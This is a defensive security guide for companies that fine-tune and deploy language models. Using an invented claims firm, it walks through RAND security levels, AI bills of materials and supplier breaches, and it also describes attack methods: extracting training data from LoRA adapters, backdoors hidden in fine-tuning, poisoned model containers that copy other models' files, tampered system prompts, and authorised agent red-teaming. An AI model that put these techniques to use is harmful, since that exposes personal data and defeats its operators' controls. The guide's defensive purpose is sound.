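# Securing fine-tuned models, system prompts and agent configurations held by integrators, resellers and enterprises

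## What integrators hold and how their security differs from a laboratory's

Most companies that sell or use an AI product rely on a language model that another organisation trained. They adapt the model to their trade, write instructions for it and connect it to their own software. Such a company is an integrator, and the organisation that trained the model is its upstream developer. Other firms often stand between the two. A host, also called an inference provider, runs models on its own machines for customers. A reseller sells access to models that others run, and some resellers are routers, which pass each request to one of many hosts.

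A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. Before release, the upstream developer normally gives the model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. An integrator can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The result is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the host loads on top of the original model.

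Adapters are small because engineers usually make them with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, and a table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds nearly 16.8 million of them. With LoRA, the engineer leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin ones, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. The two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in the original.

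The rest of what an integrator holds is text and settings. The system prompt is the standing instructions that an application sends to the model with the user's messages. In an agent, the model also calls tools, for instance to search a database or send an email, and acts over several steps. An agent therefore needs an agent configuration, which is the files and settings that define its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and credentials.

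### From the upstream developer to the end user

A fictional firm with 60 staff sells a claims assistant to insurers. It uses two models. One is an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The firm has added an adapter trained on 40,000 claim letters so that the model writes like a claims department. An outside host runs the model and adapter. The other is a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, which the firm buys through a reseller. The frontier model runs the firm's agent, which has nine tools that let it search policies, open a claim file, read uploaded documents, look up repair prices, check a claimant's earlier claims, draft a letter, send an email, book an assessor's visit and enter a payment for a human to approve.

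The upstream developer trains the open model, gives it safety training and publishes the file. The claims firm downloads a copy, and its engineers train the adapter. The adapter exists only on the machines where they trained it until they upload it to the host. The host's administrators can then normally read it too, and they could also change it. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host has to load the weights into its chips in usable form to compute with them.

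When a claims handler at an insurer types a question, the firm's application puts the system prompt in front of it, attaches the relevant documents and sends everything to the host. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the host decrypts it on arrival. The handler sees only the answer, although users can often get a model to repeat its system prompt.

Every request to the frontier model passes through the reseller, which can read the prompts and answers and could alter either. If the reseller is a router, it also chooses which host replies. The model's weights stay with the upstream developer and the cloud companies it allows to run the model, so neither the claims firm nor the reseller can access them.

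| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open model's weights | Anyone | The upstream developer, in the published copy; the firm and the host, in the copy that serves customers |
| Adapter | The firm's engineers; the host | The firm's engineers; the host |
| Frontier model's weights | The upstream developer and the hosts it authorises | The same companies |
| System prompt | The firm's staff; the host; the reseller; often users | The firm's developers; the host or reseller, as requests pass through |
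| Agent configuration | The firm's staff; the host and reseller, for the parts that travel with each request | The firm's developers; the agent, if it can write to its own files or memory |
| Claim documents and conversations | The firm; the insurer; the host; the reseller | The same companies |

Anyone who takes over an account at one of these companies gains that account's rights. Most of what the claims firm holds can be accessed through at least one account outside the firm.

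### Theft, tampering and lost safety training

Theft means copying a part. The claims firm would still have its adapter and might not notice the theft, but a competitor would have a copy of an adapter trained on 40,000 letters and might be able to recover fragments of those letters from it.

Tampering means changing a part, without necessarily taking anything. Adding one line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to treat invoices from a certain garage as already verified, could cost the insurers more than a stolen adapter would cost the firm. An altered adapter is harder to spot than an altered prompt because nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave by reading the adapter's numbers.

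A model can lose its safety training without an attacker, because fine-tuning can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. The claims firm may have done this damage itself by training on its own letters. People also remove refusals on purpose. Anyone who holds the weights can do this, including a thief who has copied a closed model.

A defence against one of these harms may be useless against another. Encrypting the stored adapter hinders theft, but it does not stop someone from adding a line to the system prompt through a developer's hijacked account, or prevent the firm's own training from weakening the model's refusals. This matters when an integrator borrows standards from the laboratories, because the one that specialists there commonly use covers only theft.

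### RAND's five security levels

That yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing an employee. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and asked the experts how feasible each attack was for each class. Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker. A protective measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters, and each level includes the measures of the levels below.

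| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access logs; no more permissions than a job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only; encryption keys in a key management system; reviews of suppliers' security |
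| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; approval by several people for sensitive steps; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them |
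| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

"Laboratory-grade" is therefore a loose term. It can reasonably be read as SL3 and above, because SL2 is still mainly fundamentals and industry best practice, done thoroughly. It is hard to establish whether the laboratories themselves reach SL3, because they do not publish their levels, as the speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops, and any laboratory where they do misses a requirement of SL2. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, and specialists are still working out what it requires. The first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,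 Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in May 2026.

RAND's experts scored the attacks against an imagined average tech company with only the protections that everybody has. The researchers equated those protections with SL1, which puts an ordinary software company at that level, but this was a working assumption and nobody surveyed companies to test it. Many of the experts also thought that organisations of all kinds already had a good number of the lower-level measures in place.

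If the claims firm is typical, it has multifactor login, a reputable cloud provider with guarded data centres, a few items from the SL2 list and no full-time security staff. RAND's researchers considered SL1 insufficient for reliable security against any but the most trivial attackers.

Moving up to SL2 would help against opportunists, but not much against the firm's own people. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats SL2 is meant to stop, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An engineer who leaves for a competitor with the adapter on a memory stick is an SL3-class attacker. The full SL3 benchmark is beyond a company of 60, since it includes an elite outside team to attack the system and security staff who have dealt with state-backed hackers. Some SL3 measures are cheap, though. RAND strongly emphasizes reducing the number of people who can access the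 weights, and in a small firm very few need access.

Attackers are also becoming more capable. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led that work, has since argued that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for a national effort to reach the top level. If so, amateurs will be able to do some of what the experts thought only professionals could do, and SL1 will provide less protection than it did.

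RAND's study also fits integrators imperfectly, because it covers only the theft of frontier weights and leaves out integrity, meaning protection against tampering. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. That is right as far as secrecy goes, since the claims firm doesn't need to hide its open model. But the firm has good reason to want to be sure that nobody has altered the copy its host runs.

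RAND's researchers also assumed that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The claims firm's open model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the common two bytes per weight. Its adapter might take up 100 megabytes, about as much as a short video. Few companies would notice a file of that size leaving their network.

A system prompt is smaller still, a few pages of text that a person could photograph. It most closely resembles research know-how, which someone can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to such secrets because, unlike weights, they generally cannot be isolated as a single digital file. The claims firm's prompt is in some ways more exposed than a laboratory's know-how, since the firm sends it to outside companies with every request.

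### A laboratory reached through its suppliers

RAND lists suppliers with access to information as an attack route, and even a leading laboratory has had trouble with them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company shared it with only about 40 others, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of users in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and continued to use it regularly. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it viewed.

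CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. Anthropic said it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member was reportedly a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks with the model.

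None of these accounts describes the users copying Mythos's weights, only using the model. The difference is large because a company can cut off an intruder's access but cannot recall a copied file. Still, if the reporting is right, the users got in through a contractor's legitimate access and a good guess, neither of which requires a state's resources. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to the model and that a leak was bound to happen.

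The SL3 benchmark calls for supply-chain security that matches the organisation's own. For a laboratory, that mostly means bringing its suppliers up to its standard. But the claims firm's host may be better defended than the firm itself, in which case the weak point is the firm's login to the host.

A test in October 2026 reached Anthropic by a similar route. Cathedral, a security start-up working under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme, set AI agents to look for ways in. Within 12 hours, they had found paths through outside business software to sales, HR and IT systems. Drawing on Cathedral's draft account, Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems, but disputes how serious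 this was and says the agents never reached weights, source code or customer conversations.

According to Anthropic, the agents got into the office software but no further. A small integrator seldom has a second layer of defence behind its office software. The claims firm keeps its system prompt, agent configuration and the 40,000 letters in the code repositories, shared drives and chat channels that its staff use every day. A host holds its adapter, and hosts can be breached too, as Fireworks AI was.

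## List what is held and rank it by what its loss would cost

The claims firm's adapter started on one training machine, but by now there is probably a copy at the host, another in a nightly backup and a third on the laptop of the engineer who tested it. The firm first needs an inventory, because it can't protect a copy it has forgotten, and then a ranking, because 60 people can't guard everything equally well.

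### Making the inventory

A practical way to start is to follow one customer's request from the application to the answer and write down every file and setting that shapes the reply. At the claims firm, these are the open model, the adapter, the system prompt, the agent configuration and the claim documents. Tracing each of these to its origin adds the 40,000 letters, the training script and the checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of the adapter that training software saves as it runs. Engineers sometimes merge an adapter into the original model, which produces a 16-gigabyte file, and nobody could tell from its size that it contains an adapter.

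Each item then gets a record with five entries. The adapter's might look like this:

| Entry | Adapter |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7, trained on 3 September, with the file's hash |
| Where every copy is | Training machine; cloud storage; nightly backup; one laptop; the host |
| Who can read it | Three engineers; the backup administrator; the host's administrators |
| Who can change it | Three engineers; the automated release job; the host's administrators |
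| What went into it | The open model (version and hash); letter set 4; the training script |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The firm can compare hashes to check that the copy at the host matches its own. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat this check, and model signing addresses that weakness.

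The entries on access should come from the permission lists in the cloud account, the code repository and the host's control panel, because staff tend to forget former colleagues and automated accounts. Access can also be indirect, since anyone who can edit the training letters can change the next adapter without having access to the adapter file.

If an insurer ends its contract and wants its letters deleted, the last entry shows which adapters the firm trained on them. It also gives each item a provisional sensitivity level. For example, an adapter trained on claim letters should have the same protection as the letters until tests show that it needs less.

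The firm won't be able to fill in some entries. The host may not tell it how many servers hold the adapter, or how long a deleted copy survives in backups. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving a gap. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that companies do the same for training data that a supplier won't disclose, recording it as a "known unknown".

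### AI bills of materials

Part of this record already has a standard form. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) covers machine-learning models as well as ordinary software. According to SPDX, its AI profile covers a model's architecture, training and dependencies, and its Dataset profile covers a dataset's source, collection method and licence terms.

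The formats have fields for this information but don't settle which ones a company must fill in. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of some 50 elements (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Several closely match the claims firm's needs, such as a model's hash, its lineage (the model it derives from) and the sensitivity of each dataset. The agencies call these "minimum elements" but also say they aren't mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson object that such a list can hardly serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, including "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. Their own shorter list, which a small integrator could complete for one adapter in an afternoon, covers a model's name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, original developer, lineage and documentation, with similar entries for datasets.

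An organisation cannot expect software to compile this list for it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested OWASP's AI bill of materials generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% named a licence, 39% named a dataset and 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had the description field filled in, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

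Some of the gaps probably arise because the generator misses information that publishers provide. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every bill, and it is unlikely that no publisher had stated an intended use. The buyer still gets an incomplete bill, and Erfan and colleagues warn against treating the existence of a bill as evidence that it is complete. The generator also reads only Hugging Face repositories, so it can describe the claims firm's open model, but the firm has to describe its private adapter itself.

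Even a complete bill would cover only part of the inventory. The G7 list has no element for the system prompt, the location of each copy or the people who can read or change it. The working group considered adding an AI system's degree of autonomy, which would show how much damage a compromised agent could do, but decided against it. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, announced for autumn 2026, should narrow this gap with fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human must approve. Those fields will still contain only declarations. As Friedman and Leiserson point out, a bill of materials can't fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a given moment, and agents may come and go within a single task. The claims firm would do well to keep the bill for its customers and a plain spreadsheet for copies and access.

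### What it would cost to make an item again

Three things are worth estimating for each item: the cost of remaking it, the harm from exposing private data that someone could recover from it, and the harm if someone changes it unnoticed. The cost of remaking it is the easiest to estimate, and for an adapter it is surprisingly low.

Suppose each of the 40,000 letters has 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Three passes over the set come to 60 million tokens. Training takes at most about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A rented chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in four hours, for well under $50. Almost all the cost is the time people spend choosing and cleaning the letters and testing the result, so losing the adapter is a minor loss if the letters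 survive.

### How much training data an adapter can give away

Harm to privacy is harder to estimate, because nobody can simply read the letters an adapter was trained on. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, began by measuring how much information an adapter can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict such a sequence, so describing one takes 704 bits (64 tokens at 11 bits each). If the trained model can describe it in fewer bits, the adapter must have stored the difference.

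Adapters on a very small model stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per adapter weight. The thinnest possible adapters on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2 to 2.5. Tan and colleagues estimate from this that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, with about 40 million adapter weights, could store 10 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since they measured nothing that large, but it is probably cautious because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

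The claims firm's 40,000 letters contain 80 million characters. If a good language model can compress English to about one bit per character, the letters also come to about 10 megabytes, so the adapter may have room for nearly all of them.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than the available capacity. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, because the model could learn to add instead of memorising answers. A policy number has to be memorised because the model can't work it out from a general rule. To imitate that case, they planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among 2,000 training prompts for a model with half a billion weights, and made three passes over the set.

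| Times the identifier appears in the set | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Rough chance that the model produces it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| Once | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 times | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 times | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The chances in the last column are calculated from the average number of bits left over, so the chance for an individual identifier will be higher or lower. Repetition greatly increases the risk, so by this measure a claimant who appears in one letter is fairly safe, while a garage owner or solicitor whose details recur in dozens of letters is not. The experiment doesn't settle whether a larger model would memorise more from a single appearance.

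The training method also mattered. Tan and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and training reinforces the correct ones. The adapter stored none of the planted secrets, because the model almost never produced one for training to reinforce. Most integrators, including the claims firm, train on finished examples, the method that did store the secrets.

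A thief can extract no more from an adapter than it stores, but the extraction takes little skill. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test on two small models fine-tuned with LoRA on emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers gave each model the text that came before a phone number in an email and let it continue with the most likely next token each time. A customer of the claims assistant could try the same thing through the chat window. Unlike the customer, a thief with the adapter faces no logs or rate limits, and can also run the open model without the adapter to see which names the adapter makes more likely.

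Even when it recovers no text, that comparison may show that a particular person's letter was in the training set (membership inference). At a claims firm, this would reveal that the person made a claim. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that adapters make membership inference easier by concentrating what the model learned in a small, portable file. Tan and colleagues, however, cite attack studies in which models fine-tuned with LoRA memorised less than models with all their weights trained. Both can be true, because an adapter can contain less memorised data and still make it easier to find.

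Small choices in training change how much a fine-tuned model memorises. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that 20 passes with LoRA still led to substantial memorisation. Joining training examples end to end reduced memorisation so sharply that the paper's defence could no longer be tested. This was a side observation in an appendix, so an integrator shouldn't rely on it alone. Removing duplicate letters and replacing names and policy numbers before training is a surer method, because an adapter can't store details that weren't in its training data.

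### The harm from a silent change

The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) imagine a cloud service that agrees to make only a small LoRA update, with thin tables at most 4 numbers wide. The service secretly makes one 20 wide to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. They propose requiring the service to prove cryptographically that it stayed within the limit. But they accept that a model changed within the limit could still misbehave, because small changes to weights can have disproportionate effects.

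So the estimate has to be based on what the item controls. The estimated loss is the number of cases the item affects each day, multiplied by the share an attacker would alter, the loss per case and the number of days before anyone notices, minus whatever later checks would catch. The number of days is usually the least certain figure and the one the firm can do most to change.

### Whether a stolen model adds to misuse

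How much the theft of a fine-tuned open model matters for misuse depends on what a thief could do with it compared with what the same person could do, for similar money and effort, with the best public model. People who handle these models often argue that theft hardly matters, since a criminal can download the original model and strip out its refusals. RAND likewise sees no value in securing copies of a public model.

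The claims firm's adapter would help a fraudster only slightly, because any decent open model can write convincing letters. The adapter would add the house style of a claims department, which might help someone impersonate an insurer, but pasting a few genuine letters into a prompt would work nearly as well.

The argument doesn't cover privacy. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model on patient notes, a thief may want the fine-tuned model for the notes, which the original doesn't contain. The original being public doesn't reduce the harm to patients if their notes are exposed.

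Losing a fine-tuned model is also more serious if the fine-tuning added a rare capability. For example, a security company might train an open model on its private collection of unpublished software flaws. A useful test is how hard the model would be to recreate. Stealing it gains an outsider little if they could match it with public data and a few thousand dollars, but saves them years of work if specialists took that long to gather the examples. The answer can change as open models improve, so it needs rechecking periodically.

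The clearest exception is a fine-tuned version of a closed model. Some developers let customers run a closed model on their own machines, and a thief who copies a fine-tuned version from there also gets the developer's model and can remove its safety training. The adapter would be of little use without the original model.

The argument also does not cover attacks on the firm itself. With the adapter and the public model, a fraudster can rebuild the claims firm's letter-writing model and try different wordings of a claim until one produces a letter accepting liability. Nobody at the firm would see the failed attempts. On balance, the argument is sound for general misuse of an ordinary business adapter, but it does not justify leaving the adapter unprotected.

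### Ranking the claims firm's items

The firm and its figures are invented, so another company should use its own figures. An engineer costs $800 a day. Rewriting the agent configuration would take 15 days, and redoing the system prompt and the adapter would take 10 days each. A claims specialist paid $45 an hour spent two minutes cleaning each letter, which came to $60,000 for the whole set.

A breach costs $20 for each person affected. The letters name 30,000 people, 600 of them in four or more letters. The agent's credentials give access to 50,000 live claim files, and the firm keeps conversation logs on 12,000 people.

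The assistant handles 600 claims a day, and an attacker alters only six of them (1%) to avoid notice. The firm counts the insurers' losses as its own.

- **System prompt:** a false line adds $1,500 to each payment. Human approvers catch half, and the insurers' accounts reveal the rest after 20 working days. The loss is 6 × $1,500 × 20 × 0.5 = $90,000.
- **Agent configuration:** the attacker switches off human approval and enters wholly false payments of $3,000. The loss is 6 × $3,000 × 20 = $360,000.
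- **Adapter:** six letters a day contain errors that cost $500 each to put right, and it takes 60 working days to trace them to the adapter. The loss is 6 × $500 × 60 = $180,000. An altered open model or training set would do the same damage.

| Item | Making it again | Private data | Silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration | $12,000 | $1,000,000 | $360,000 |
| Training letters | $60,000 | $600,000 | $180,000 |
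| Adapter | $8,000 | $12,000 to $600,000 | $180,000 |
| Conversation logs | None | $240,000 | None counted |
| Open model at the host | None | None | $180,000 |
| System prompt | $8,000 | None | $90,000 |

The table ranks each item by the largest of its three figures rather than their sum, because a single incident seldom causes all three losses. The agent configuration comes first although it is cheap to write, and the adapter, which the firm probably considers its main asset, comes third. The open model contains no secrets but still ranks above the system prompt.

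If a breach cost only $5 a person, the configuration would still rank first because of the false payments, but the logs would drop to last. Narrower credentials would make a bigger difference, because most of the $1,000,000 loss would disappear if the agent could open only the file it was working on. A weekly test that caught an altered adapter within five working days would cut that loss from $180,000 to $15,000. The minimum set of controls should be based on comparisons like these.

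The adapter has the widest range in the table. The low figure applies if a thief recovers only the 600 people who appear repeatedly, and the high one if the firm can't tell who is affected and has to treat all 30,000 as exposed. The firm can narrow the range by copying Tan and colleagues' method. Before the next training run, it adds a few dozen invented claimants to the letters, some once and some four or more times, and afterwards tries to extract their policy numbers from the model. If it can extract the numbers that appeared only once, the firm should plan for the high figure.

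## Keep stored weights and adapters from being copied

The claims firm can't keep its adapter to itself, because the host needs a copy to run it. Fireworks AI, a host in California with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026, and the intruders reached some customers' model weights. Fireworks and several customers have since published accounts of the breaches.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

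On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. As David explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the intruder used them to read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, from jobs customers ran to evaluate their models. Some customers had stored API keys there, the passwords programs use to access other programs. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (requests to running models and their answers).

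Fireworks revised this a month later. After investigating with Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, it confirmed on 9 November that the breach had also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The October bulletin had given customers no reason to think their weights were at risk, but for some customers they were.

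By then there had been another breach, through a supplier. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there. The data they reached included internal Fireworks data, invoices, payment histories and datasets, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful entry to its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to a Chinese summary of its bulletin, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

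Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got its credentials. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. The models may work almost as well as the finished versions if they were checkpoints from late in training, but they are worth much less if the intruder got only parts of files.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows that a customer can take days to learn which of its data was exposed. Notion makes workspace software and used Fireworks partly to classify users' AI chats for a feature called Insights. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that malicious actors had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved. The final dataset, confirmed on 8 November, contained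 chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

Fireworks says it has no evidence of leaked inference traffic and that its inference service keeps no data by default. Both statements are consistent with Notion's, presumably because the classification jobs used a stored dataset.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the most far-reaching case. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training. A few of the records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's online business tools and, from there, reach archived source code, customer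 support emails and more credentials.

The attacker began with read-only access to old training data. On 29 October they used one of the stolen credentials to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026), attackers stole a service provider's credentials and entered cloud storage that Uber had created for the provider's work. They accessed images of driver's licences showing the names, home addresses and dates of birth of 149,346 people in the United States. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. The credentials didn't give access to any other Uber systems.

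Uber's notice does not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The dates are consistent with this, since the provider alerted Uber on 9 October, the day Fireworks published its first bulletin. The link to Fireworks is better established for Notion and Cursor, because both name Fireworks and Fireworks has named both as customers it is helping.

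David points out that nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases. According to Bloomberg, Fireworks links a criminal group to the early October breach but doesn't say who carried out the later one. Notion, Cursor and Uber don't report losing any weights, so it isn't public whose unfinished models the intruder reached.

### LLMjacking

Fireworks describes its breaches as part of a wave of attacks that security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it. The seller typically runs a gateway that forwards buyers' requests with a stolen key, so buyers can use the model cheaply while the key's owner is billed.

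Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm Mandiant published their findings on these attacks in early November 2026. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Greig also reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others who sell the access.

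This would explain why the Fireworks intruder went for secrets in evaluation jobs. Companies often evaluate several models side by side, so these jobs can hold keys to several providers. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May, before the Fireworks intrusion, hackers got into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, an evaluation service, and compromised the AI provider keys that customers had stored with the company.

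If the aim at Fireworks was to resell access, the datasets and weights may have been a by-product. A group that sells access has no obvious use for someone's half-trained adapter, but it could sell the file or demand money to keep it private, and the owner loses control of the file either way.

The claims firm's own exposure comes from the key it uses with its reseller. At $100,000 a day, misuse of the key would add more than $4,000 an hour to the bill, and a monthly invoice would reveal it far too late. The firm should set a daily spending limit and check that it stops requests, because some providers only send an email when the limit is reached. A limit that stops requests also stops the product once someone else has used it up, so the firm needs separate keys for testing and production, with a very low limit on the test key.

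### ModeLeak: one model that could copy the others

An attacker can gain access through a model itself. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws its researchers found in 2024 in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running models. Google has fixed both, but the mistake behind them is easy to repeat on any platform.

A model on Vertex AI came with a container image, a package of the software that runs it. The researchers replaced a harmless model's image with one that opened a remote connection to them, then deployed the model in their own test project, as an engineer might deploy one from a public website.

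The software ran under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. This identity had read-only access, but that access was far too broad. The researchers used it to find the other deployments in the project, download their images and copy the storage buckets that contained the deployed models. The buckets also held the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's control panel had greyed out the export button for those models, but the researchers could still copy the files directly.

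The other flaw was in custom training jobs. Anyone with permission to create one could run code under an identity that could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the project, and open every table in its data warehouse. An administrator could easily have granted a junior engineer that permission without much thought.

Unit 42 attacked only its own project, but its test is directly relevant to the claims firm, whose engineers try out new open models every few months. If they do this in the project that contains the adapter, they rely on the platform to stop one model's software from accessing another model's files.

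### Why limits on outgoing traffic miss adapters

RAND's SL4 limits on outgoing data suit frontier weights because those weights are large, but an adapter is far smaller. For a table of *d* rows and *k* columns, a LoRA adapter adds *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, where the rank *r* is the width of LoRA's thin tables.

A typical model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each with seven large tables. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and three to the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. At rank 16, the adapter adds these numbers to each layer:

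| Tables in one layer | Size of each | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 |
| Attention: key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 2 × 16 × 5,120 = 163,840 |
| Feed-forward: three tables | 4,096 × 14,336 | 3 × 16 × 18,432 = 884,736 |
| All seven | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 42 million numbers, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each. The whole model is 16 gigabytes, about 190 times as large. A rank 8 adapter on the query and value tables alone is only 7 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email.

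Suppose a company limits the data leaving its servers to 1 gigabyte a day. A thief would need 16 days to copy the whole model but only two hours to copy the adapter, and an alarm set at 1 gigabyte a day would never go off.

A much tighter limit could work on a server that sends out only letters. The assistant's 600 letters a day, at 2,000 characters each, come to 1.2 megabytes. With a limit of 5 megabytes a day, copying the 84-megabyte adapter would take more than two weeks. But the claims firm can't set such a limit, because its model runs on a host's machines. The other copies of the adapter are in cloud storage, in a backup and on a laptop, and those connections routinely carry far more than 84 megabytes. The firm therefore has to rely mainly on controlling who and what can read the file.

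### Controls on stored copies

Cloud providers let customers divide what they store into projects, each with its own permissions. The claims firm should test new models in a project that contains no adapters or claim letters, so that a poisoned model has nothing valuable to copy. Unit 42 likewise recommends keeping test and production environments apart and letting very few people deploy models next to sensitive ones. Cursor's experience also supports separation, since the attacker never reached the separate code-hosting system from which it ships its editor.

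The firm can do something similar at its host by opening separate accounts for evaluation and production. A key stolen from an evaluation job then wouldn't give access to the account with the adapter. Separate accounts probably wouldn't have helped much against the Fireworks intruder, who was using the host's own internal credentials.

Inside each project, every program should have its own service identity with as few rights as possible. For the claims firm, these might be:

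| Program | What it may do | What it has no need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read the current letter set; write to one output folder | Read earlier adapters; connect to the internet |
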